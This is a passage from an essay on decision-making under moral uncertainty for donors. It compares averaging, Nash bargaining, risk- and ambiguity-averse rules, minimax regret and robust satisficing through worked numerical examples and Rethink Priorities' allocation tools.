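A commenter on Rohin Shah's newsletter, defending Christiano's reasoning, suggested that the influence of views on which this world is a lost cause will go to other worlds. One can understand this as a trade between representatives who don't yet know which world they are in.

*Metanormative Methods*, Rethink Priorities' guide to combining moral views, describes such a trade as a bet for leverage. A representative bets that her resources will turn out to be effective. If she wins, she gains money when it can achieve a lot by her standards, and if she loses, she gives up money that would have achieved little. The representatives can make this trade even if they agree on every probability.

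For example, a person might have equal credence in a fussy view and an easygoing one. There is an even chance that her world is lost by the fussy view's standards, in which case money achieves nothing on that view. Otherwise the world is open, and spending all her money on the fussy view's cause would achieve 1. On the easygoing view, all her money achieves 1 in either world. If each view gets a fixed half of the money, the expected value is 0.25 on the fussy view and 0.5 on the easygoing one. The Nash solution gives the easygoing representative all the money in the lost world and the fussy representative three-quarters of it in the open one, which raises the expected values to 0.375 and 0.625.

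This supports part of the commenter's claim, since the fussy view has no influence in the lost world. But its representative must get something in return for that, and several conditions must hold.

The world must be lost in the sense that money can't improve it by the fussy view's standards, and a low expected value isn't enough. There must also be open worlds that the representatives considered possible when they made the deal. If these are rare, the payment may be small. With equal credence, the fussy representative already owned half the money in the open worlds, so she can at most double her share there.

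The hardest condition to meet is commitment. Once the easygoing representative learns that the world is open, she has to hand over half of her money and gets nothing in return. The representatives are imaginary, and the person whose views they represent has probably never made such a deal. If humans had already driven species to extinction before she was born, she could never have bargained over whether that would happen. She has to ask what the representatives would have agreed to behind a veil of ignorance, and then keep to it.

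A person who reduces a fussy view's share whenever its cause looks hopeless should therefore raise that share above her credence in the view when the cause looks promising. If she only ever reduces it, she is giving the fussy view less weight rather than honouring a bargain. She might still be right to do so because its influence is small, but that reason comes from averaging.

### The disagreement point

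Real negotiators usually know what will happen if they walk away. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out that there is no such fact for moral views, so one has to pick a disagreement point that gives sensible results. They consider three candidates: the worst available outcome for each view, a lottery in which each view's chance of deciding equals its credence, and doing nothing.

The choice matters a great deal. In one example, Abdullah has four grant applications and is evenly split between two forms of utilitarianism.

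| Application | All sentient creatures count | Only humans count |
|---|---|---|
| Cash transfers to poor people | 10 | 10 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
| Eradicating a disease locally | 15 | 9 |
| Testing random chemicals on rats | −50 | 0 |

Nobody would fund the rat experiments, but including them changes which grant Abdullah should make. If we ignore them, the worst outcomes on the two views are 10 and 0, so eradicating the disease has a Nash product of 5 × 9 = 45 and cash transfers have a product of 0. If we include them, the worst outcomes are −50 and 0, and the products become 65 × 9 = 585 for eradicating the disease and 60 × 10 = 600 for cash transfers. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest taking the worst outcomes only from options that no other option beats on every view, which solves this case.

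A badly chosen disagreement point can reintroduce fanaticism. Suppose a person has 99 per cent credence in one view and 1 per cent in another, and must choose between two options. Each view values a different option at 1 and the other at 0. If failing to agree would be worth −1,000 on the 99 per cent view and only −1 on the other, the Nash solution is the option that the 1 per cent view favours, because the representative of the more credible view has so much to lose from disagreement that she gives in.

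Starting from proportional shares avoids this, because every representative can always fall back on her own money. It is also easy to explain to a donor. But it makes Proportionality an assumption of Moral Marketplace Theory, so the theory's recommendation of proportional giving isn't independent evidence for it.

### Counting views

A good method shouldn't give different advice because someone describes one view as two. The Nash formula meets this standard when credences are used as exponents. Splitting a view with credence 0.3 into two identical copies with credence 0.15 each doesn't change the result, because x⁰·¹⁵ × x⁰·¹⁵ = x⁰·³.

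The version without exponents fails this test. In the example with the robust plan, View 1's favourite got 37.5 per cent of the money. If View 2 had two representatives who agreed about everything and owned 15 per cent each, the product would count View 2's gain twice, and View 1's favourite would get 33.3 per cent. If View 1 had two representatives instead, its favourite would get 41.7 per cent. Kaczmarek and colleagues consider the difference between the two formulas unimportant for their purposes, and they are right about their own cases, but anyone dividing real money would do better to keep the exponents.

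### Shares for implausible views

Plant sees it as a major advantage of bargaining that it contains fanatical views. If someone has a tiny credence in a religion according to which a donation can save a soul from eternal damnation, the religion's representative gets a tiny share of the money and can do little harm.

The drawback is that every view gets its share, even when that share achieves little. Plant describes a person with 60 per cent credence in total utilitarianism, on which reducing existential risk is hundreds of times as cost-effective as reducing poverty. She has 40 per cent credence in a view on which only making existing people happy matters, and poverty is the priority. She gives 40 per cent of her money to reducing poverty, and so loses nearly 40 per cent of what it could have achieved by the standards of the view she thinks more likely. Someone with 1 per cent credence in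 each of twenty eccentric views would give them a fifth of her budget, unless their representatives could find something better to fund together.

Averaging would ignore most of those twenty views, and it might let one take everything. Which of these is worse depends on whether stakes can be meaningfully compared between views. If they can, the person in Plant's example is neglecting something she has good reason to care about. If they can't, she has no basis for saying that more is at stake on one view than on the other.

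Greaves and Cotton-Barratt raise another difficulty for people who like bargaining because it recommends splitting a donation. When returns are constant, the Nash formula ranks giving 60 per cent to one charity and 40 per cent to another equally with a lottery that gives the whole sum to one or the other with those probabilities. Most people who want to split their donations wouldn't be equally happy with the lottery, which suggests that the formula doesn't capture what they want.

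In their 2019 draft, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively concluded that bargaining was worse than at least one form of averaging. In the version published in 2024, they considered it an open question whether bargaining is better or worse than averaging that scales each view by the spread of the values it assigns.

### How much the method changes the answer

Rethink Priorities has built a tool that applies several of these methods to the same moral views, which Rethink Priorities calls worldviews because they include attitudes to risk. Each worldview gives weights between 0 and 1 to things such as humans, fish, future people, pleasure and justice. The tool combines these weights with estimates of what 19 imaginary charitable projects would achieve.

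In one exercise, the researchers modelled the effective altruism community as a parliament dividing a budget among nine projects, three each in global health and development, animal welfare and global catastrophic risks. In a 2019 survey, 67 per cent of respondents identified most with utilitarianism, 12 per cent with another form of consequentialism, 8 per cent with virtue ethics and 3.5 per cent with deontology. The researchers gave two-thirds of the seats to utilitarians, a quarter of whom cared only about reducing suffering. The remaining third went to worldviews further from standard utilitarianism, including a large egalitarian group meant to represent people who focus on animals.

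| Method | How it decides | Where the money went |
|---|---|---|
| My Favourite Theory | Follows the worldview with the highest credence | Strongly towards catastrophic risks |
| Expected choiceworthiness | Picks the highest credence-weighted average | Shrimp welfare and AI risk |
| Ranked-choice voting | Eliminates the project with the fewest first choices, then repeats | Shrimp welfare |
| Approval voting | Picks the division that most delegates find good enough | Several causes, with little for standard global health |
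| Moral marketplace | Lets each worldview spend its own share | The widest spread |
| Nash bargaining | Starts from the same shares and allows deals | Almost the same as the marketplace |

In this tool, "moral marketplace" means that each worldview gets a share and doesn't trade with the others. Nash bargaining gives almost the same results because deals are rare. As a rule of thumb, Rethink Priorities thinks a deal requires a compromise project that each side considers at least half as good as its favourite, and worldviews that focus on animals, on people alive now and on future generations seldom share such a project. The tool also can't represent deals over time, which might be more common. Its results are therefore more informative about shares than about bargaining.

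Part of the spread comes from the default assumption that returns diminish with the square root of spending, which leads even My Favourite Theory to divide the money among several projects. The researchers found it hard to agree on the inputs and chose default values that gave intuitive rankings. When they increased the scale of one project, a campaign for laws against existential threats, tenfold, both expected choiceworthiness and Nash bargaining came to favour it, but approval voting didn't. The results of Nash bargaining still depend on how much a project achieves, even though they are unaffected by the scale a moral view uses to measure value.

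Davis (2025), the organisation's chief executive, took the point further in *We Should Be More Uncertain About Cause Prioritization Based on Philosophical Arguments*. He split credence equally among all the worldviews in one set of runs and among only the consequentialist ones in another. Under the same moral and factual assumptions, the choice of method could send at least 75 per cent of the money, and sometimes nearly all of it, to any of the three cause areas. In the consequentialist runs, adding a tenth project, on cruel methods of pest control, substantially changed the result of a voting rule that scores each project by how many others it beats.

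Some conclusions are less sensitive to the choice of method. One member of the Rethink Priorities team was struck by how well animal welfare work held up under many kinds of uncertainty, about methods as well as moral views, since it combines a good chance of making a difference with a very large scale.

In 2026, Rethink Priorities launched a Cross-Cause Fund that uses this research to allocate donors' money. It scores other charitable funds under 14 worldviews, then takes a weighted average of the recommendations from nine methods of combining those worldviews. According to *Cross Cause Fund our first distribution round*, it uses several methods because no single one is universally accepted as correct. That is a sensible hedge, but someone still has to choose the weights, and averaging is itself a method that a supporter of bargaining could reject.

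## Aversion to risk among moral views

Diminishing returns and bargaining can both favour a robust plan even for someone who doesn't mind risk. Someone who does mind it may also accept a lower average in return for a plan whose value varies less across moral views. If that preference is rational, Plan B deserves a larger discount than averaging alone gives it.

### Rules that penalise spread

One way to penalise spread is to average the square roots of the scores rather than the scores. A gain then counts for less on a view where the plan already scores well. Plan B, which scores 1 on View 1 and 0.05 on the other two views, gets 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × √0.05, or 0.767. Plan R, which scores 0.6 on every view, gets √0.6, or 0.775, which is narrowly higher. Plan B is as good as a plan that scores 0.588 on every view. The penalty for spread is therefore 0.127 off Plan B's average score, slightly more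 than the 0.115 needed to make the donor switch to Plan R.

Maximin chooses the option with the highest worst score. Regret is the gap between what a plan achieves on a view and the most that any available plan would achieve on it, and minimax regret chooses the option whose largest regret is smallest. Plan B's largest regret is 0.55, on Views 2 and 3, and Plan R's is 0.4, on View 1, so minimax regret favours Plan R over Plan B. If the donor can combine the plans and returns are constant, putting about 42 per cent of her money into Plan B and the rest into Plan R cuts the largest regret to 0.23.

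| Rule | Plan B | Plan R | Choice | What the rule needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.715 | 0.6 | B | Credences and a common unit |
| Average of square roots | 0.767 | 0.775 | R | Credences, a common unit and a common zero point |
| Maximin (worst score) | 0.05 | 0.6 | R | A list of views and a way to compare levels between them |
| Minimax regret (largest regret) | 0.55 | 0.4 | R | A list of views, a list of options and a common unit |

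Moving the zero point doesn't affect which plan wins under averaging, but it can under the square-root rule. Adding 0.1 to every score changes the totals to 0.850 for Plan B and 0.837 for Plan R, so Plan B wins. The result also depends on how risk-averse the donor is. If she raises the scores to the power 0.6 instead of 0.5 (the square root), Plan B wins by 0.750 to 0.736.

Maximin ignores credences, so the donor would have to choose Plan R even if she were 99.9 per cent sure of View 1. It also depends on how high each view's scores are. Subtracting 1 from both of View 1's scores doesn't change how View 1 ranks any gamble, but it makes Plan R's worst score −0.4 and Plan B's 0, so maximin then requires Plan B. A single far-fetched view can also determine the choice. If the donor gives a one-in-a-million credence to a fourth view on which Plan R is worth −1 and Plan B is worth 0, maximin again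 favours Plan B.

Minimax regret doesn't need a common zero point, because regrets are differences. But it does depend on how units compare across views. If a unit on View 1 counted for more than about 1.4 units on the other views, the best choice under minimax regret would be Plan B. Adding an option that nobody will choose can also change which plan is best. Suppose the donor discovers Plan C, which is worth 1.2 on View 1 and nothing on the others. The largest regret is then 0.6 for Plan R, 0.6 for Plan C and still 0.55 for Plan B, so under minimax regret she should switch from R to B.

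### Where an attitude to risk could come from

The square-root curve looks arbitrary if the donor simply picked it. It would be better justified if it came from the moral views themselves, since some of them may already imply how much risk is acceptable. *Decision Under Normative Uncertainty* (Dietrich and Jabarian, 2021) works out what this would involve.

In one example, a person is evenly split between two risk-averse moral views. One option has a certain outcome, worth 4 on one view and 0 on the other. A second option has an even chance of an outcome worth 4 on both views and an outcome worth 0 on both. Risk aversion reduces this gamble's value on each view from its average of 2 to 1, the figure the square-root rule would give. Overall, each option offers an even chance of 4 or 0, but the person can take the average in four ways.

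| What she averages | Option with uncertain value | Option with uncertain facts |
|---|---|---|
| Each view's value for the option (ordinary averaging) | 2 | 1 |
| Each view's value for each final outcome | 2 | 2 |
| Each view's value for the overall spread of 4s and 0s | 1 | 1 |
| Each view's value for the spread that remains once the facts are known | 1 | 2 |

Ordinary averaging penalises risk that comes from the facts, but not risk that comes from doubt about values. That is odd for someone who is certain that risk aversion is correct. The Paris School of Economics says in its summary of the work that the ordinary method overrules our beliefs about the correct attitude to risk. In an earlier version of the paper, Dietrich and Jabarian (2018) conditionally defended the third method because it bases the attitude to risk on those beliefs.

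Under the third method, the donor would calculate the value of a 70 per cent chance of 1 and a 30 per cent chance of 0.05 under each view. If all three views use the square-root rule, the value is 0.588 under each, and she should choose Plan R. If all three are neutral about risk, it is 0.715, and she should choose Plan B. If only View 1 is averse to risk, the average is 0.7 × 0.588 + 0.3 × 0.715, or about 0.63, and she should still choose Plan B. She should choose Plan R only if her combined credence in views with this degree of risk aversion is at least about 91 per cent.

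Dietrich and Jabarian prove that all four methods always agree only if the person is certain that a gamble is worth the average value of its outcomes. They point out that hardly anyone is certain of this, so most people must choose between the methods. But anyone who wants a large discount on Plan B needs to be nearly certain of the opposite. Total utilitarianism in its usual form is neutral about risk, so a donor who takes it seriously gets a smaller discount.

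### Conflict with the axioms

Dietrich and Jabarian compare moral uncertainty with the original position, a thought experiment in which people choose without knowing who they will be or what they will value. John Rawls argued that people in this position should use maximin, while the economist John Harsanyi argued that they should maximise expected utility.

Harsanyi also proved that a group's utility is a weighted sum of its members' utilities if the group follows any unanimous preference and the preferences of both the group and its members obey the standard axioms of expected utility. Replacing the members with moral views gives an argument against any further penalty for spread, because a weighted sum includes no such penalty.

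Suppose a donor has equal credence in two moral views, both neutral about risk, and scores a plan by taking the square root of its expected value on each view and averaging the results. She has two plans. One is worth 1 on the first view and 0 on the second, and the other is worth 0 on the first and 1 on the second. Each plan scores 0.5. Tossing a coin to choose between them has an expected value of 0.5 on both views, so it scores about 0.71. She would therefore pay to toss a coin between two plans she ranks equally, and once it had landed, she would have the same reason to pay for another toss.

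She can avoid this by taking the square root of each final result instead of each view's expected value. But then she may reject an option that is better on every view. Suppose one plan has an even chance of being worth 1 on every view or 0 on every view, and another is certain to be worth 0.4 on all of them. If the views are neutral about risk, the gamble is better on all of them, by 0.5 to 0.4. The donor would choose the safe plan, because it scores √0.4, or about 0.63, and the gamble scores only 0.5.

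The theorem allows the donor to be averse to spread in one case, when every view is itself averse to risk. Dietrich and Jabarian note, following the economist Amartya Sen, that the utilities representing someone's choices between gambles needn't measure how valuable the outcomes are. The utility that a risk-averse view assigns to a score may therefore be the square root of the score, and the donor can average those square roots without breaking any axiom or overruling a unanimous verdict. So aversion to spread is easier to defend when it comes from the views than when the donor adds it herself.

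### The case against moral hedging

Philosophers often use "moral hedging" for any decision affected by uncertainty about which moral view is right. Ordinary averaging counts as hedging in this sense, even when it leads to staking everything on one plan. In *Against Moral Hedging*, Nissan-Rozen (2015) gives a counter-example to the rule of maximising expected moral value and to a larger family of rules for moral uncertainty. Nissan-Rozen suggests that the rule fails because it relies on meaningless comparisons of amounts of moral value between theories.

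If this is right, it undermines the case for Plan R as much as the case for Plan B, because every rule in the first table compares either units or levels between views. The donor could still use My Favourite Theory or the Nash bargaining formula, which doesn't need a common unit.

A counter-example shows only that people shouldn't always maximise expected moral value, not that they never should. In *Rationality and Moral Risk*, Tarsney (2017) offers what he calls a moderate defence of hedging. Comparison seems possible in his later case of Clara, who values pleasure and is unsure only about beauty.

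Makins would have a person ask how much she would desire an option if a given theory were true, rather than how much value the theory assigns to it. All the numbers then measure one person's desires, so nobody has to convert one theory's units into another's. Makins thinks this also deals with swamping and makes room for theories that assign no numbers, such as the Ten Commandments. A drawback is that a moral view's influence depends partly on what the person wants. A selfish donor may find that little is at stake on a demanding view because she wouldn't much want to meet its demands.

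Another objection, Weatherson's charge of fetishism, applies to the motives of a donor who picks Plan R because it is morally safe. In his example, Martha would prefer steak to tofu and is fairly confident that eating meat is permissible. If she is right, the cow's interests give her no reason to order tofu, so only a concern for morality as such could lead her to order it.

Hicks, in *Moral Hedging and Responding to Reasons*, accepts the theory of motives behind this objection, on which an action has moral worth only if it responds to moral reasons. But Hicks argues that people who don't know the moral truth have non-ideal moral reasons, and that caution can be a proper response to those reasons. Martha's doubt about animals may give her such a reason even if eating meat is permissible. Hicks adds that refusing to hedge because one wants to preserve the moral worth of one's own actions looks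 rather fetishistic too.

### Credences that are hard to state

So far, the donor has assigned an exact probability to each view. Many people can't assign one to utilitarianism, and some would avoid Plan B for that reason rather than because of its spread.

In *On the desire to make a difference*, Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022) illustrate ambiguity aversion with two urns. One holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones, and the other holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on the first urn, whichever colour wins. Both bets yield either a prize or nothing, so what these people dislike about the second urn is not knowing the odds. *The Moral Burden of Ambiguity Aversion* (2020) likewise distinguishes risk, where decision theorists assume that a person can form precise probabilities, from uncertainty, where she cannot.

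One model gives each option a score of

(1 − α) × highest expected value + α × lowest expected value

where the highest and lowest are taken over all the probabilities the person considers reasonable. The higher α is, the more she dislikes ambiguity. At 1, only the lowest value counts.

Suppose the donor can say only that her credence in View 1 is between 0.5 and 0.9. Plan B's expected value is then between 0.525 and 0.905, while Plan R's is 0.6 at any credence. Plan R has the higher score if α is above about 0.8, even if she doesn't mind spread. If her range were 0.6 to 0.8, Plan B would be worth at least 0.62, and no amount of ambiguity aversion would favour Plan R. A donor who says she is too unsure to back Plan B should therefore ask whether her range extends below 0.58, the credence at which the two plans have the same expected value.

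### Robust decision making

People who plan for the distant future face a similar problem with facts. They call it deep uncertainty when they can list plausible futures but can't rank them by likelihood, or don't know what they are missing. *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad 2022) examines robust decision making, a method that Robert Lempert and colleagues developed at the RAND Corporation around 2000.

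In one application, Robalino and Lempert compared a carbon tax, a subsidy for energy-efficient technology, and a combination of the two. They built a computer model in which many different people decide how to use energy. Evidence fixed some inputs, such as the level of carbon in the air before industrialisation, but gave only a range for others. They used a search algorithm to pick 1,611 combinations of inputs to represent the plausible futures. They then varied the five inputs that mattered most and calculated each policy's regret in every resulting scenario. They found that the combination could do better than the tax alone if people had different preferences and either the technologies offered growing returns to scale or people could learn about them by adopting them.

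In the final step, analysts search the full range of inputs for futures in which the recommended policy fails. They can use these failures to design a better policy and then repeat the process. In a flood-defence example from *Institutional Decision-Making Heuristics*, published by the British Society for the Philosophy of Science, they might try a new arrangement of walls.

Lempert and colleagues define a robust strategy as one with small regret over a wide range of futures, "using different value measures". Mogensen and Thorstad leave values aside for simplicity, but the same procedure could test a plan against moral views as well as futures. This might help the donor even if she keeps her rule of choice. If she looked for weaknesses in Plan B and found a version worth 0.9 on View 1 and 0.5 on the others, its average would be 0.78, and by ordinary averaging she should prefer it to both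 original plans.

### Good enough on many views

Researchers in this field often go further and recommend a new rule, robust satisficing. Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2011) write in *What Makes A Good Decision?* that a person should ask what a "good enough" outcome is, then seek the option that produces it "under the widest set of circumstances". The rule therefore needs a threshold for "good enough" and a way to measure how wide a set of circumstances is.

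The choice of plan can depend on the threshold. Suppose the donor's credence in View 1 lies between 0.5 and 0.9, and she measures a set of credences by the share of this range it covers. If an average of 0.6 is good enough, Plan R passes across the whole range and Plan B across 80 per cent of it, so she should choose Plan R. If the threshold is 0.65, Plan R never passes and Plan B passes across two-thirds of the range, so she should choose Plan B. Mogensen and Thorstad found no guidance from Lempert and colleagues on what counts as small regret, and presume that decision-makers set the threshold themselves.

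Wanting robustness is not alone a reason to settle for an option that is good enough. An older robustness rule, Martin Starr's domain criterion, selects the option that is best under the largest share of the possible probabilities. If the donor applies it to her range of credences, she should choose Plan B, which is best across 80 per cent of that range.

Mogensen and Thorstad defend satisficing by treating each probability assignment as a voter. Starr's rule is like an election in which everyone votes for one candidate, so similar candidates can split the vote. If 60 per cent of voters prefer a combined tax and subsidy to a tax alone, the combination wins. But if the combination comes in two versions and its supporters divide evenly between them, the tax wins with 40 per cent. Robust satisficing is like approval voting, in which people vote for every candidate they find acceptable, so both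 versions keep their support. Vote splitting matters because almost any plan can be divided into several slightly different ones.

This advantage disappears if "good enough" means having low regret, because a new option can raise the regret of the old ones, as Plan C did. Lempert and colleagues usually use regret, but for this reason Mogensen and Thorstad recommend a fixed threshold. They add that a runaway greenhouse effect that made the Earth uninhabitable would be a catastrophe even if it had become unavoidable and so involved no regret. The argument shows that approval voting is better than voting for one candidate, but they accept that other voting methods, which use no threshold, may be better still.

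A deeper problem is that the way of measuring sets may amount to a probability. If the donor treats every credence between 0.5 and 0.9 as equally likely to be right, her overall credence is the average, 0.7. Plan B is then worth 0.715 again, and she has no deep uncertainty left.

Mogensen and Thorstad's possible answer is that none of the credences in the range is the right one. On this account, the evidence supports only a vague state of mind, which the whole range represents, so a measure of the range isn't a probability. They aren't sure how persuasive this will be, and they find the objection harder to avoid when people count possible futures instead of probabilities, because exactly one future will happen. A donor who counts moral views faces the same difficulty if exactly one of them is true, because a measure of how many views approve of a plan then looks very much like a set of credences.

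There is also little evidence that robust satisficing works over long periods. Analysts have used these tools for only a few decades, so nobody has seen how well they perform over a century. Mogensen and Thorstad conclude that the case for the rule must rest mainly on its intuitive appeal.

### Aversion to achieving nothing oneself

The scores of Plans B and R measure what the donor's own money achieves. Taking their square roots makes her averse to risk in the difference she makes, which isn't the same as being averse to risk in how well the world goes. If the rest of the world is worth 100 units on every view, the totals are 101 or 100.05 with Plan B and 100.6 with Plan R. The square-root curve is almost straight over this small range, so Plan B wins when she takes the square roots of the totals, as it does on plain averaging.

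Aversion to spread in the world's total value can even favour fussy views. Suppose the future is worth 0.81 on an easygoing view and 0.01 on a fussy one, on a common scale with a common zero point. If we represent the aversion by taking the square root of total value, the same small gain counts nine times as much on the fussy view, because the total is so much lower there. Someone averse to the world going badly should then give the fussy view extra weight rather than discount it for being fussy.

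Greaves and colleagues argue that aversion to risk about how much difference one makes conflicts with benevolence, which they define as preferring whatever makes the world better.

| | Value of the world if heads | Value of the world if tails |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 |
| Option A | 20 | 10 |
| Option B | 10 | 21 |

Options A and B both give the world an even chance of being worth 10. Otherwise it is worth 20 with A and 21 with B, so B is better. Economists say that B stochastically dominates A, because it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value and a better chance of reaching some. But A is certain to add 10 to the world's value, while B has an even chance of adding 0 or 21. Someone who averages the square roots of these amounts scores A at 3.16 and B at 2.29, and so chooses A, the worse option. Ordinary aversion to risk in the world's total value would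 still favor B.

The same aversion can lead a group to do worse than it could. Greaves and colleagues describe two people who can each save about two lives for certain or take a gamble that saves four or none. The gambles are linked so that exactly one will succeed. If the safe option also does a little harm, they do better if both gamble, since together they are sure to save four lives without the harm. But if each fears saving nobody, both choose the safe option.

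The same pattern can arise with moral views. Suppose two donors each give equal credence to two views. Each can fund a cause worth 1 on one view and 0 on the other, or a compromise worth 0.45 on both. A donor who applies the square-root rule to her own gift prefers the compromise, by 0.67 to 0.5. If both donors choose it, the total is 0.9 on each view, but if they had funded opposite causes, it would have been 1 on each. A movement whose donors all hedge individually can therefore achieve less on every view than one whose donors back different causes.

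Greaves and colleagues suggest that people who still prefer the safe option may be trying to make their own lives more meaningful. They claim only that this isn't pure benevolence, not that it is always wrong. A donor may reasonably want to avoid finding out at the end of her life that she achieved nothing. But this desire is about her own life, and it gives her no reason to think that Plan R is better for the world.

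### A tilt towards what people can measure

Ambiguity aversion doesn't have to conflict with stochastic dominance, but it can make a group do worse if each person applies it to her own contribution. It also favours aims with well-measured effects. Trials can narrow estimates of what bed nets achieve, but nobody can run a trial on preventing human extinction. Someone who dislikes ambiguity in the difference she makes may therefore fund bed nets even if her best estimate favours reducing extinction risk.

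Greaves and colleagues respond that the chance of extinction is already very uncertain, and that there is no particular reason to think efforts to reduce it make the world's total value more ambiguous. They also mention, without pursuing it, that the effects of bed nets on the distant future may be extremely uncertain too. Estimates of the benefits of bed nets seem precise partly because they cover only the first few years.

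A similar tilt may exist among moral views. People are often surer how much credence they give to a familiar view than to one they met last month. If they penalise vague credences, they will favour the values they grew up with. That would have been a poor policy for most people in the past. A view may also be unfamiliar either because it is mistaken or because nobody around them has thought about it, and ambiguity aversion does not distinguish between the two.

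### Hedging because one reasons badly

The philosopher Richard Chappell gives a different defence of hedging in *A principled conservative impulse*. He worries that people often find bad arguments convincing. Someone who acts on every argument she can't immediately refute is easy to exploit, but dismissing whatever sounds outrageous will leave her with the moral blind spots of her society. Chappell recommends following arguments wherever they lead while being cautious about acting on fragile beliefs.

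Chappell suggests that the donor imagine a sub-agent for each moral perspective she finds reasonable, give each one some resources, and let them bargain. He compares the case for committing everything to one option to the argument that people should be certain of every necessary truth, including digits of π they haven't calculated. He thinks both arguments idealise too much to guide fallible people.

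The donor should express some of this caution in her credences. If she has often gone wrong by trusting arguments like the one for View 1, she should lower her credence in that view, and that may be enough to favour Plan R by averaging alone. But she may have no idea how far to lower it, and her reasoning about that could also be wrong. A habit of never staking everything on one argument protects her from errors she can't estimate. So Chappell's case for hedging doesn't require her to dislike spread for its own sake.

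The protection should also depend on what could go wrong. Chappell asks people to consider whether it would do more harm to support a cause such as shrimp welfare if the arguments for it are bad, or to ignore it if they are good. He distinguishes wasting money on something pointless from doing damage that could destroy trust in a larger moral project, as stealing to give might. As a rule of thumb, he suggests moderate support for long shots that can't do much harm, and a strict veto on anything that seems outright evil, however high its expected value. Plan B achieves little if View 1 is wrong but harms nobody, so Chappell's advice would probably lead the donor to give it part of her money.
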